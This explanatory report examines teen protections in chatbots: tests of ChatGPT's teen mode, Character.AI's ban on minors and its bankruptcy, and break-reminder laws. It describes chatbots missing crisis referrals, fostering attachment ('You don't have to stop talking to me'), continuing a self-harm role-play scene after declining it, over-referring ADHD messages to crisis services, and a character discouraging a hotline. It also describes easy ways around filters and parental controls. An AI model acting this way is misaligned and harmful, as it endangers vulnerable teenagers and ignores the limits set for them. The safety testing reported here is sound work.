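The institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, comes from the fourth row. After the launch, 26% of replies gave no resource of any kind, compared with 23% before it. Chance could easily explain that difference of about six replies out of 201, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently on two occasions. The number of replies that gave a hotline fell by about 20, which is harder to attribute to chance.

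Most of the replies that counted as misses did suggest talking to a trusted adult. After the launch, 94% of all replies did, so at most 6% suggested neither a trusted adult nor a resource, compared with at most 13% before. The replies may well have improved by this looser standard. Whether the standard is good enough depends on whether the teenager has a trusted adult to talk to.

The changes in hotline referrals also varied widely by topic.

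| Topic | Named a hotline before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Other mood problems | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

The changes for depression and substance use were large enough to suggest a systematic cause. That cause might not have been the teen mode, because OpenAI could have updated the underlying model between the two rounds, as the institute acknowledges. Replies after the launch were also about half as long, which left less room for a phone number or a question. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have shown whether ChatGPT's replies had changed for everyone.

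Before the launch, nearly every reply to these messages contained a question, often about whether the teenager was safe or had taken anything. Afterwards, only 13% contained one, a drop that may matter as much as the loss of hotlines. One tester wrote that a friend had sent a picture of a cut, said goodbye and stopped answering, and ChatGPT did not ask where the friend was. By contrast, when Nepal and colleagues tested ChatGPT's default model outside the app in September 2026, it almost always asked about safety. This suggests that the app's settings caused the drop, though the two sets of conversations were very different.

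Although the replies to the matched prompts were shorter, their average reading level rose from about eighth grade to nearly tenth grade, partly because ChatGPT used more clinical terms, such as "compensatory running". ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in 27 of its replies to 30 messages about ADHD, though the clinicians judged that none of the messages needed one.

The institute sets a 95% standard for crisis referral on five severe harms: suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, psychosis and mania, and eating disorders. ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and eating disorders. For suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies gave some resource both before and after the launch. For eating disorders, the share rose from 78% to 83%. Missing the standard on one harm is enough for the institute's lowest safety rating, so ChatGPT would probably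 have received that rating without the new mode as well. The institute had already given the same rating to ChatGPT's mental-health support in November 2025.

ChatGPT did much better at withholding dangerous help. It generally did not supply methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and it refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play in both rounds. Clinicians judged much of the advice sound. In one conversation about an eating disorder, ChatGPT refused to give a minimum calorie count, recognized a fluttering heartbeat after purging as a physical danger, and repeatedly urged the teenager to tell her mother and see a paediatrician.

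OpenAI disputes the findings. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), the company said its larger-scale data showed more hotline resources appearing to under-18s during the test period. It did not give the numbers. Such a count can rise because more teenagers use ChatGPT when school starts, or because more conversations involve a crisis. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would need to publish how often ChatGPT showed a hotline in conversations that warranted one.

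The testers' prompts can't establish that share either, because they show how ChatGPT responds to a given message, not how often real teenagers send it. All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the institute did not calculate how often its raters agreed.

The institute's funding and advocacy could also bias its judgement, though in opposite directions. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, which could make its verdict gentler. But the group also campaigns for legally required protections, and a harsh verdict helps that campaign. This is another reason the detailed scores are more informative than the rating.

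### Why the parental alerts stayed silent

To find out what triggers an alert, the testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and played four teenagers in crisis. One was suicidal, one was harming herself and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the teenagers said explicitly what they were doing or planning. No parent account received an alert within OpenAI's target of one hour.

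Alerts did arrive on two accounts that testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, 541 messages that warranted a crisis resource produced two alerts on one account, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, 251 such messages produced two alerts on the other account, both within an hour of the testing on those topics. None of the post-launch alerts gave the time of the conversation, so a parent would not know whether it happened that morning or the night before.

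The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of any one message. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a suicide plan without their parents being alerted. The institute's reading of the results is plausible, but there are at least two others.

OpenAI says that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and that testers may have finished most of the conversations too early. The institute found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stands by its interpretation. Only the accounts linked for longer can show whether alerts failed for reasons other than the delay, and the institute did not say how many there were. The weeks-old accounts had all been linked for much longer than three hours, so the delay could explain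 part of the difference between old and new accounts.

The alerts may also be rare. Four alerts in 792 messages is about one in 200, although the system may avoid sending repeats. At that rate, a dozen short conversations could easily produce none, whether or not the account's history matters. A better test would link all the accounts a day in advance, have a few weeks of sensitive conversations on half of them and homework conversations on the other half, and then send the same disclosure from each.

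None of these explanations is very comforting for a parent who expects to hear about an emergency. OpenAI added the three-hour delay to its help page only after reviewing the institute's draft. The institute found that some mental-health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

However, more alerts would not always be better. The suicidal teenager in the test, a 14-year-old called Amara, lived with an abusive father and told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. The test counts the missing alert as a failure, but alerting the father could have endangered a real girl in her situation. Trusted Contact, the adult version of this safeguard, lets users choose who is alerted, while a teenager's alert goes to whichever parent has linked an account.

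### How easily a teenager can get round the other controls

During scheduled Study Hours, ChatGPT puts "@study" at the start of each message by default, but a teenager can leave Study Mode by deleting that tag once in each chat. When the testers did so, ChatGPT completed every assignment. Even in Study Mode, a pop-up often offered a "Show me the answer" button.

The homework reminder appeared in 91% of runs with Study Mode off, but ChatGPT then completed all 80 assignments, up from about 80% of assignments before the launch. OpenAI told Fried that it had deliberately made Study Hours flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. These results suggest that tutoring modes will mostly affect students who want to use them, though whether the modes protect learning is a separate question.

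Quiet Hours were much stricter because the app shut down completely. Teenagers could get around them only by changing the time zone on their device. Basing Quiet Hours on the parent's clock would prevent this.

The limits on friend-like talk had little effect on ChatGPT's replies. The institute sent 168 messages about friendship, identity and growing up from accounts with stated ages of 13 and 17, and most replies after the launch were functionally identical to the earlier ones. When a tester confessed to a crush on ChatGPT, it declined the romance but offered to keep chatting in a friendly way. When a tester mentioned friends who worried about how much they talked to it, ChatGPT answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when another person might be a danger to the teenager, but rarely did so when the worry was about attachment to ChatGPT.

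The romance filter was also rather literal. It caught "I want to kiss you" but missed "Are you cheating on me?", to which ChatGPT replied as the user's partner. In a role-play about a woman with a gun, ChatGPT said it wouldn't act out someone threatening self-harm, then continued the scene in the next sentence.

*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, who says that the product isn't acting very differently from the earlier version. That is a fair description of the friend-like talk but less accurate for the crisis replies, which changed considerably, and not always for the worse.

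### How ChatGPT estimates age, and how it goes wrong

These protections apply only when ChatGPT recognizes that a user is a teenager. Anyone can enter a false date of birth, so in January 2026 OpenAI began using behaviour and account data to estimate whether a user is a minor, without asking for identification. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as account age, usual times of activity, patterns of use and the user's stated age. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds general topics of conversation. No single signal is conclusive, since a teacher, for example, may ask about eighth-grade algebra every afternoon.

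The system can wrongly place an adult in the teen version or leave a child in the adult one. A misplaced adult keeps the account and receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. To leave the teen version, they must send a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company, which deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the images. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who objected to giving up their privacy to correct OpenAI's mistake. A child in the adult version gets no such prompt and has little reason to complain, so public complaints will reveal far more about misplaced adults than about misplaced children.

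OpenAI says it chooses the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age, which should reduce the number of minors treated as adults but increase the number of adults treated as minors. Neither of its two pages gives an error rate. The best available figure is 12%, the share of minors that the system classified as adults, according to people inside the company who spoke to the Wall Street Journal and were cited in Futurism's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's Adult Mode*. The Journal was reporting on OpenAI's plans to allow erotic conversations for adults, and the system may have improved since then. There is no comparable figure for adults classified as minors.

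An example shows why both error rates matter. Suppose that 100,000 of a million users are teenagers, and that the system classifies 12% of the teenagers as adults and 5% of the adults as teenagers. (Only the 12% comes from reporting.) It would leave 12,000 teenagers in the adult version and put 45,000 adults in the teen version, where they would make up about a third of the users. Each extra percentage point of error would affect 1,000 teenagers or 9,000 adults. A company that cared only about the number of mistakes would therefore try harder to avoid misplacing adults, even if it missed more teenagers. But leaving a 13-year-old in crisis in the adult version can do much more harm than giving an adult an unwanted content filter.

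The institute also tested age estimation. Testers opened several accounts with a stated age of 19. Over seven days, in more than 160 chats, they sent about 1,000 prompts on puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and said that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction system can take up to two weeks and deliberately relies on several signals, so a seven-day test can't show that the accounts would never have moved. The testers were also adults pretending to be children, and the system might have correctly detected signs that they were adults. Still, two weeks is a long time for a child in distress. OpenAI says it adds weaker content protections in the meantime, but the testers saw no change in safeguards.

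The remaining disagreement is whether telling ChatGPT "I'm 13" should be enough to turn on the teen protections. People say such things in jokes and stories, so OpenAI has a reason to wait for other evidence. However, it could turn the protections on at once and remove them if other signals suggested the user was an adult. Some adults would lose access to some content for a few days, but far fewer children would go unprotected.

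### Should the law require age checks?

As of August 2026, American states were considering nearly 100 bills on chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, argues against many of the proposals. It objects to age checks for everyone because children can get past the easy ones by lying about their birthday, while the accurate ones, which require ID, make every adult reveal their identity and exclude people without ID.

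ITIF also opposes blanket bans and legal limits on time and content. It points out that children can get around a time limit by opening another account. Companies facing vague rules about harmful material may block useful information about mental health or sexuality to avoid lawsuits. A ban would cut off young people who have nobody else to talk to at night.

Instead of these measures, ITIF recommends parental controls, crisis-referral procedures and a "child flag". Parents would set the flag once on a child's device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it. Such a flag could have identified a 13-year-old who claimed to be 19, without a selfie or two weeks of observation.

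It would do so only if the parents had set it, which is the main weakness of ITIF's approach. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* argues that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. Default protections also reach teenagers whose parents do nothing. The test gives some support to both positions, since it shows that a teenager can easily get round several parental controls and that default protections can fail to reach a child who has lied about their age.

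Common Sense Media and ITIF agree on more than their slogans suggest. Common Sense Media supports separate versions for minors, and ITIF cites OpenAI's age prediction as an industry practice to build on. Both also want chatbots to refer suicidal children to crisis services. ITIF prefers age estimation to ID checks and cites a rate of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds from Yoti, a company that estimates age from faces. That figure is weak evidence about ChatGPT, which starts by estimating age from behaviour, and it doesn't measure how often such systems misjudge adults.

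Opponents of age checks also warn that the checks push users elsewhere. According to an opinion piece in Reason (2025), use of VPNs, which disguise a user's location, rose by as much as 1,400% when Britain introduced online age checks. This is good evidence that many people avoided the checks, but it doesn't show how many were children, whether the increase lasted, or whether those who left ended up somewhere more dangerous.

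Bills in Congress take several of these approaches. The GUARD Act would require age verification for companion chatbots and ban minors from them. The CHATBOT Act relies more on parents, who would oversee their children's use through family accounts. ITIF supports that emphasis but objects to the bill's requirement to keep records of children's conversations, because a hostile parent could use them to find out that a teenager has asked about their sexuality. The digital-rights group EFF adds that hackers and identity thieves would also want these records.

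The SAFE KIDS Act would put more of the burden on companies by requiring them to assess and reduce risks to children before a launch, before each major update and once a year (Senator Curtis's office, *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, 2026). The companies would do the assessments themselves, so the law's value would depend partly on whether outsiders could check the results.

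## Character.AI's time limit and chat ban for under-18s

Character.AI is an app where people create AI characters and talk to them as friends, fictional heroes or romantic partners. In November 2025, the company began barring under-18s from these conversations, which were by far its most popular feature. Most of the evidence on the ban's effects comes from executives' remarks, news interviews and Reddit posts, even though a ban seems easier to evaluate than a change in how a chatbot words its replies, because it either stops teenagers from chatting or it doesn't.

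### From filters to a ban

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide that February after months of intimate conversations with its characters. The same day, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, the company introduced changes to block sexual conversations with minors. But Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that Futurism soon found characters devoted to suicide, including one that discouraged Futurism's reporters from contacting a hotline.

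Over the following year, Character.AI filtered the characters teenagers could talk to, limited romantic conversations, and added time-spent notices and optional activity summaries for parents. These features relied on users' self-reported ages, which are easy to fake, as The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* points out.

Character.AI announced the ban on 29 October 2025. From that day, under-18s could chat for at most two hours a day, and the limit would shrink to zero by 25 November. The company said it was responding partly to regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter in chats, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*.

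To find minors who had lied about their age, Character.AI introduced a model that estimated users' ages partly from the characters they chose. Adults misclassified as minors could prove their age to Persona, which also checks ages for ChatGPT. A misclassified adult loses more on Character.AI than on ChatGPT, whose teen version still allows open-ended conversation. Some adults said they would rather leave than upload an ID. One 20-year-old asked why anyone would "risk identity theft for a replaceable app".

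Character.AI phased in the cutoff, starting in the United States on 24 November and then extending it to other countries, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. Some of the heaviest teenage users got several more weeks of hour-long chats, as Jones reported in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. Teenagers could also still reread old conversations and make videos with the characters.

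The main replacement for chat was Stories. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* compares it to choose-your-own-adventure apps. A teenager picks two or three characters and a genre, writes or generates a premise, and then chooses between branches of the plot. Stories keeps the fiction but removes the free conversation in which a character can become a confidant. People used Character.AI mainly for that conversation. Karandeep Anand, the chief executive at the time, told The Verge that users spent a "much smaller percentage" of their time on features other than chat.

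### How much difference a two-hour cap could make

Character.AI's active users average about 120 minutes a day on it, according to a court declaration described in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). If teenagers were similar, the initial two-hour cap probably left most of them unaffected, because a minority of very heavy users usually pulls up such an average. Harrison Dupré, in *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats*, quotes a self-described minor who reported spending 13 hours a day on the app. A two-hour cap would cut that user's time by 85%, but it would not affect someone who chatted for 90 minutes a day until the limit tightened.

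Outside data suggest much lower use. Jones cites estimates from Similarweb, a web traffic tracking company, that American visitors used Character.AI's website 26 times a month, for about 18 minutes each time. That is about 8 hours a month, compared with 60 at the company's rate. The website figures exclude the mobile app, which may explain much of the gap. Neither source reports under-18s separately, so it's unclear how many teenagers the cap affected.

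A time limit also doesn't change what a character says during the two hours allowed. It could weaken a habit or leave more time for sleep, but a dangerous exchange about suicide can take only a few minutes.

### Where the teenagers went

Anand, who heads Character.AI, said that the company's earlier restrictions had already reduced its under-18 user base, "because those users went into other platforms, which are not as safe". He gave no numbers and didn't explain how the company knew where its users had gone, and the claim makes Character.AI look better than its competitors.

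Some of those teenagers may have stayed by opening new accounts as adults, which would make the company's records show fewer minors. Character.AI tried to stop users from changing their age or signing up again with a different one, but Anand acknowledged that someone can always get around an age check. He said that fewer than 10% of users declared themselves under 18, and that the company wouldn't know the real share until it started using its age model.

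State attorneys general later gave a similar figure. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they told a court about 2.1 million of the 21.6 million American accounts created by March 2025 had a declared age under 18. They added that the company had probably recorded many other minors as adults. The ban would not apply to those users unless the age model identified them as minors.

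Total user numbers don't show the ban's effect either. The attorneys general cited more than 20 million monthly users, while the October 2026 declaration gave about 12 million. If those figures were comparable, declared minors could account for only about 2 million of the 8 million who left. But the figures may cover different periods or use different definitions, and Rijo notes that the declaration doesn't say whether its figure predates the ban. 404 Media's *'Lobotomized'* reports that Character.AI had also annoyed users in general with advertisements, usage limits and a smaller choice of models.

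Whether moving to other chatbots made teenagers less safe depends on which ones they chose. Anand accepted that some might go to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play in Common Sense Media's tests. A teenager who did so would probably lose the romantic role-play but could still confide in the chatbot. One who moved to a companion app with weaker filters could easily be less safe than before.

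### Relief, grief and gradual withdrawal

Some teenagers welcomed the ban. One self-described minor on Reddit called the app a drug and wrote that they had tried to quit but couldn't, so "having it taken away is for the better". This is a good argument for a compulsory limit, since break reminders and optional timers require the most effort from people who already find it hard to stop.

Others were distraught. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025), which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting, quotes a 13-year-old who said she was losing her memories with the characters. Another teenager used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available. The user who reported chatting for 13 hours a day wrote that Character.AI had stunted their social skills but also that it "kinda keeps me alive".

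Sudden removal can hurt such a person because they lose something they experience as a relationship, just when they would normally turn to it for comfort. Ni and Yang's comparison with a therapist who ends treatment without a transition seems to fit this case better than it fits a single refused message. The attachment isn't necessarily a sign of illness. Nina Vasan of Stanford Medicine told the Journal that difficulty logging off means "the tech worked exactly as designed".

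Gradual withdrawal is meant to soften both losses. A shrinking daily limit gives teenagers time to save their conversations, say goodbye and find other support while the character is still available. Character.AI consulted teenagers through the nonprofit ConnectSafely on how to announce the ban, and worked with the organizations Koko and ThroughLine to direct at-risk users to help. Still, the standard schedule allowed less than four weeks. The grace period gave more time to some of the users who were probably most attached, but it prolonged conversations that the company had decided minors shouldn't have.

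None of these accounts measures teenagers' wellbeing before and after the ban. People who post on Reddit or speak to reporters probably have stronger feelings about it than those who simply closed the app.

The cutoff reached some countries later than others, so Character.AI could have collected better evidence by surveying teenagers in both groups of countries during the gap. If it used a usage threshold to decide who got the grace period, it could also have compared users just above and just below that threshold, who would have been similar in most other respects.

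### Was the ban justified?

Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families suing, said he had not seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). The case for the ban is that the company had tried narrower safeguards for a year and still didn't consider the product suitable for minors. A ban depends only on identifying users' ages correctly, which is difficult, but it avoids the need for filters that work in every conversation with every user-created character.

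Meetali Jain, a lawyer who represents several other plaintiffs, called the ban a "good first step" but told Nolan that the company hadn't addressed the psychological impact of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent. She also objected that the features that create dependence remained in place for adults. A 17-year-old who loses access can presumably return to much the same product at 18.

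Both could be right, because a product can be bad for teenagers overall while removing it is bad for some of those already attached to it. Only existing users go through withdrawal, while any protection also covers every teenager who would otherwise have started later. That favours closing chat to new teenage users at once and giving existing ones a longer, better supported exit. The argument is weaker if new teenagers start on a less safe app instead.

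Anand hoped that other companies would follow Character.AI voluntarily, but competitors have a reason not to, since they stand to gain the teenagers it turns away. A law that covered every company would leave those teenagers fewer companion apps to choose from. The day before Character.AI's announcement, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal said they would introduce the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from companion chatbots, according to BusinessGhana's repost of a TechCrunch article, *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*.

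Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, defended the voluntary approach, comparing it to age ratings for films and video games. She argued that American free-speech law encourages companies to choose their own audiences. Garcia favoured more regulation and said that age verification was "meaningless" unless the company explained how it would work. A legal ban would also face the problem of identifying minors.

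### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after the ban. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs along with potential liabilities from litigation and "regulatory engagement". The financial figures give little support to the idea that banning teenagers ruined the business.

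Monthly revenue peaked at $5.3 million in August 2026, nine months after the ban. Subscriptions brought in $2.8 million that month and advertisements $2.5 million, up from $0.5 million in July 2025. Revenue might have grown faster if teenagers had still been chatting, but their departure did not cause an obvious collapse.

Costs were a much larger problem. From January to August 2026, the company's monthly spending averaged about $7 million on computing and $2.5 million on salaries and benefits. These two costs alone exceeded its best month's revenue by more than $4 million, about half of its monthly operating loss of $8–9 million. This supports the admission, reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), that the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. The ban may even have saved some money, since chats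 cost money to run, though the company attributed its savings to cheaper hardware, open-weight models and a smaller staff.

The ban also could not resolve claims about earlier events. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over harm to young users, including the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company and its founders the next day. The lawsuits and pressure from regulators helped bring about both the ban and the bankruptcy, so the order of events doesn't show that one caused the other.

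### What happens to the ban after the sale

On 2 December 2026, Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the investment firm Octave Advisors backs the buyer. Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Both deals need approval from the court, which scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

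Before the auction, 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale. The buyer's initial $10 million offer covered chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts and put no privacy limits on the buyer, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The company says that under the final terms, no under-18 accounts or associated data will transfer. That promise can protect only users whom Character.AI has identified as minors, so the conversations of a 14-year-old who passed as an adult could still be sold.

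The company says the buyer is committed to maintaining its safety standards. But the attorneys general pointed out in October that the ban is voluntary and a new owner could reverse it at any time. They want any buyer to restrict minors' open-ended chats and check ages using more than the date of birth a user enters.

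## Break reminders and notices that the user is talking to an AI

A break reminder appears after a long session and suggests that the user stop. The user can dismiss it and keep chatting, which Character.AI's ban did not allow teenagers to do. An AI notice tells users that they are not talking to a person. Both safeguards cost companies little and restrict almost nobody, and New York, California and China now require versions of them, but there is little evidence that they help.

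### ChatGPT's break prompt

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT on 4 August 2025. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT*, these "gentle reminders" tell people how long they have been using the service and suggest a pause. OpenAI said it judged its success by whether people left after doing what they came for, rather than by time spent on ChatGPT.

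In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace the idea of break reminders to research that OpenAI began after giving ChatGPT a more humanlike voice in May 2024. Outside testers had thanked the new voice more often than usual, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI's safety researchers then joined a team at MIT to survey more than 4,000 users and run a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average, so the researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break.

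They weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some people at OpenAI considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. The company took up the suggestion only months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

The doubters were right that the study couldn't show breaks would help, but that was a reason to test the reminder in a randomised trial rather than drop it.

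### What the laws require

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026, according to LexBlog. New York regulates "AI companions". AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) defines these as systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters.

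Under the rule in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), operators must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. The rule does not mention breaks, although Governor Hochul's announcement, reposted by Flack Broadcasting, describes the notices as intended to "interrupt extended use".

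California's SB 243, as published in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake it for a human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) says the law doesn't explain how to apply this test, and suggests that companies may want to disclose anyway. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI. At least every three hours, it must also remind the minor that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

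According to a July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier, broader draft would have required the opening and three-hour notices for users in general. It would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging people to use them more. The final law contains neither requirement.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 (Chen, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026). According to City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 18 requires providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and to repeat this in a pop-up if someone shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must also remind users to watch their time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion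 and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the two-hour reminder as a measure for users who show signs of dependence, but in the full text it applies to everyone.

| | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| Who gets timed reminders | All users | Known minors | All users |
| Interval | At least every three hours | At least every three hours | Every two hours of continuous use |
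| What the reminder must convey | The user is not communicating with a human | Take a break; the chatbot is artificial and not human | Pay attention to time spent |
| Consequence of a violation | Penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can claim at least $1,000 per violation | Fines of up to about $15,000, or $30,000 if the violation harms someone's life or health |

None of the three laws defines how long a pause has to be before a new session begins. Many people use chatbots in short bursts, such as the 18-minute visits that Similarweb estimated for Character.AI's website. Someone who opened a companion app for 18 minutes at a time, ten times a day, would use it for three hours but might not see a timed reminder.

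It's also unclear how far the American laws cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. New York's law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. California's covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that the law should unambiguously cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because people often turn to them for help with a task and end up confiding in them. Someone who asks for help with a tense email to a colleague may start venting about the colleague. They cite an American survey in which about a quarter of users had turned to AI for emotional support.

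The American laws will produce little evidence about whether reminders work. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and to describe their protocols on suicide. They won't have to report how many reminders they showed or what users did next. China requires larger providers to assess how long people use their services, among other things, but the results go to regulators and don't have to be published.

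### Does long use cause harm?

These laws are based on the assumptions that long use causes harm and that an on-screen message changes how people behave or how attached they become.

The best-known evidence on break reminders comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the study that prompted OpenAI's researchers to suggest breaks. It reports a trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

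The assigned voices and topics had no significant effect on these outcomes. That doesn't rule out small effects, since each combination of voice and topic had only about 110 participants. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The trial doesn't show that heavy users would have been better off using ChatGPT less, because it randomised how people talked to ChatGPT, not for how long. Suppose lonely people chat for half an hour a day, everyone else chats for five minutes, and chatting has no effect on loneliness. The heavy users would still finish the month lonelier, and cutting their use to five minutes wouldn't help them. Measuring loneliness at the start reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a breakup in the second week could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to chat.

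A summary by the MIT Media Lab reports that voice mode was associated with better wellbeing when people used it briefly and worse outcomes when they used it for long periods each day, but this result has the same problem. To find out whether less use helps, researchers would have to assign some heavy users to cut down.

Participants in these trials also used the chatbots for only short periods. Those in the ChatGPT trial had to talk to it for five minutes a day, which comes to 140 minutes over 28 days, less than New York's law allows between two reminders. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did compare use with non-use, by assigning 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks with either a companion chatbot or word games. It found no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships. This suggests that short daily chats are fairly harmless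 on average, but it is little evidence about the effects on someone who talks to a companion for four hours every night.

Shi and colleagues found a less reassuring result in the ChatGPT trial. Participants said at the beginning and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal conversations, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those assigned open-ended conversations, the preference for humans fell by 5.4% and the preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned non-personal topics.

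This is better causal evidence than the comparison of heavy and light users, because the topics were assigned at random. However, Shi and colleagues report the change within each group but don't directly test the difference between groups, and people who say they would rather talk to an AI may not see less of their friends. The original analysis found no significant effect of the assigned topics on contact with real people. If the shift in preferences matters, it also weakens the case for relying on timed reminders, because it appeared after conversations of about five minutes a day.

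*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so. Those who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing.

The effect along this path was very small. Zhang and colleagues measured it in standard deviations, which describe how far people typically are from the average. One standard deviation more chatbot use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact, and each standard deviation more contact was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives 0.024 standard deviations lower wellbeing, which would be about a third of a point on a scale like IQ, where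 a standard deviation is 15 points.

Even this small link may not be causal. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use and in-person contact in the same follow-up survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they already had less company. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also didn't complete the follow-up. 404 Media reports that a separate 12-month survey of 2,149 people, also described by PsyPost, linked more chatbot use to more loneliness, but that survey has a similar limitation.

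If chatbots harm people mainly by taking time from human contact, the value of a break depends on how people spend it. 404 Media also describes a study of new college students in which texting a randomly chosen person had a significant effect on loneliness, but talking to a chatbot did not. A reminder that leads someone to message a friend might therefore help more than one that leads them to another app. None of the three laws requires the reminder to suggest contacting anyone.

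### Does a reminder change anything?

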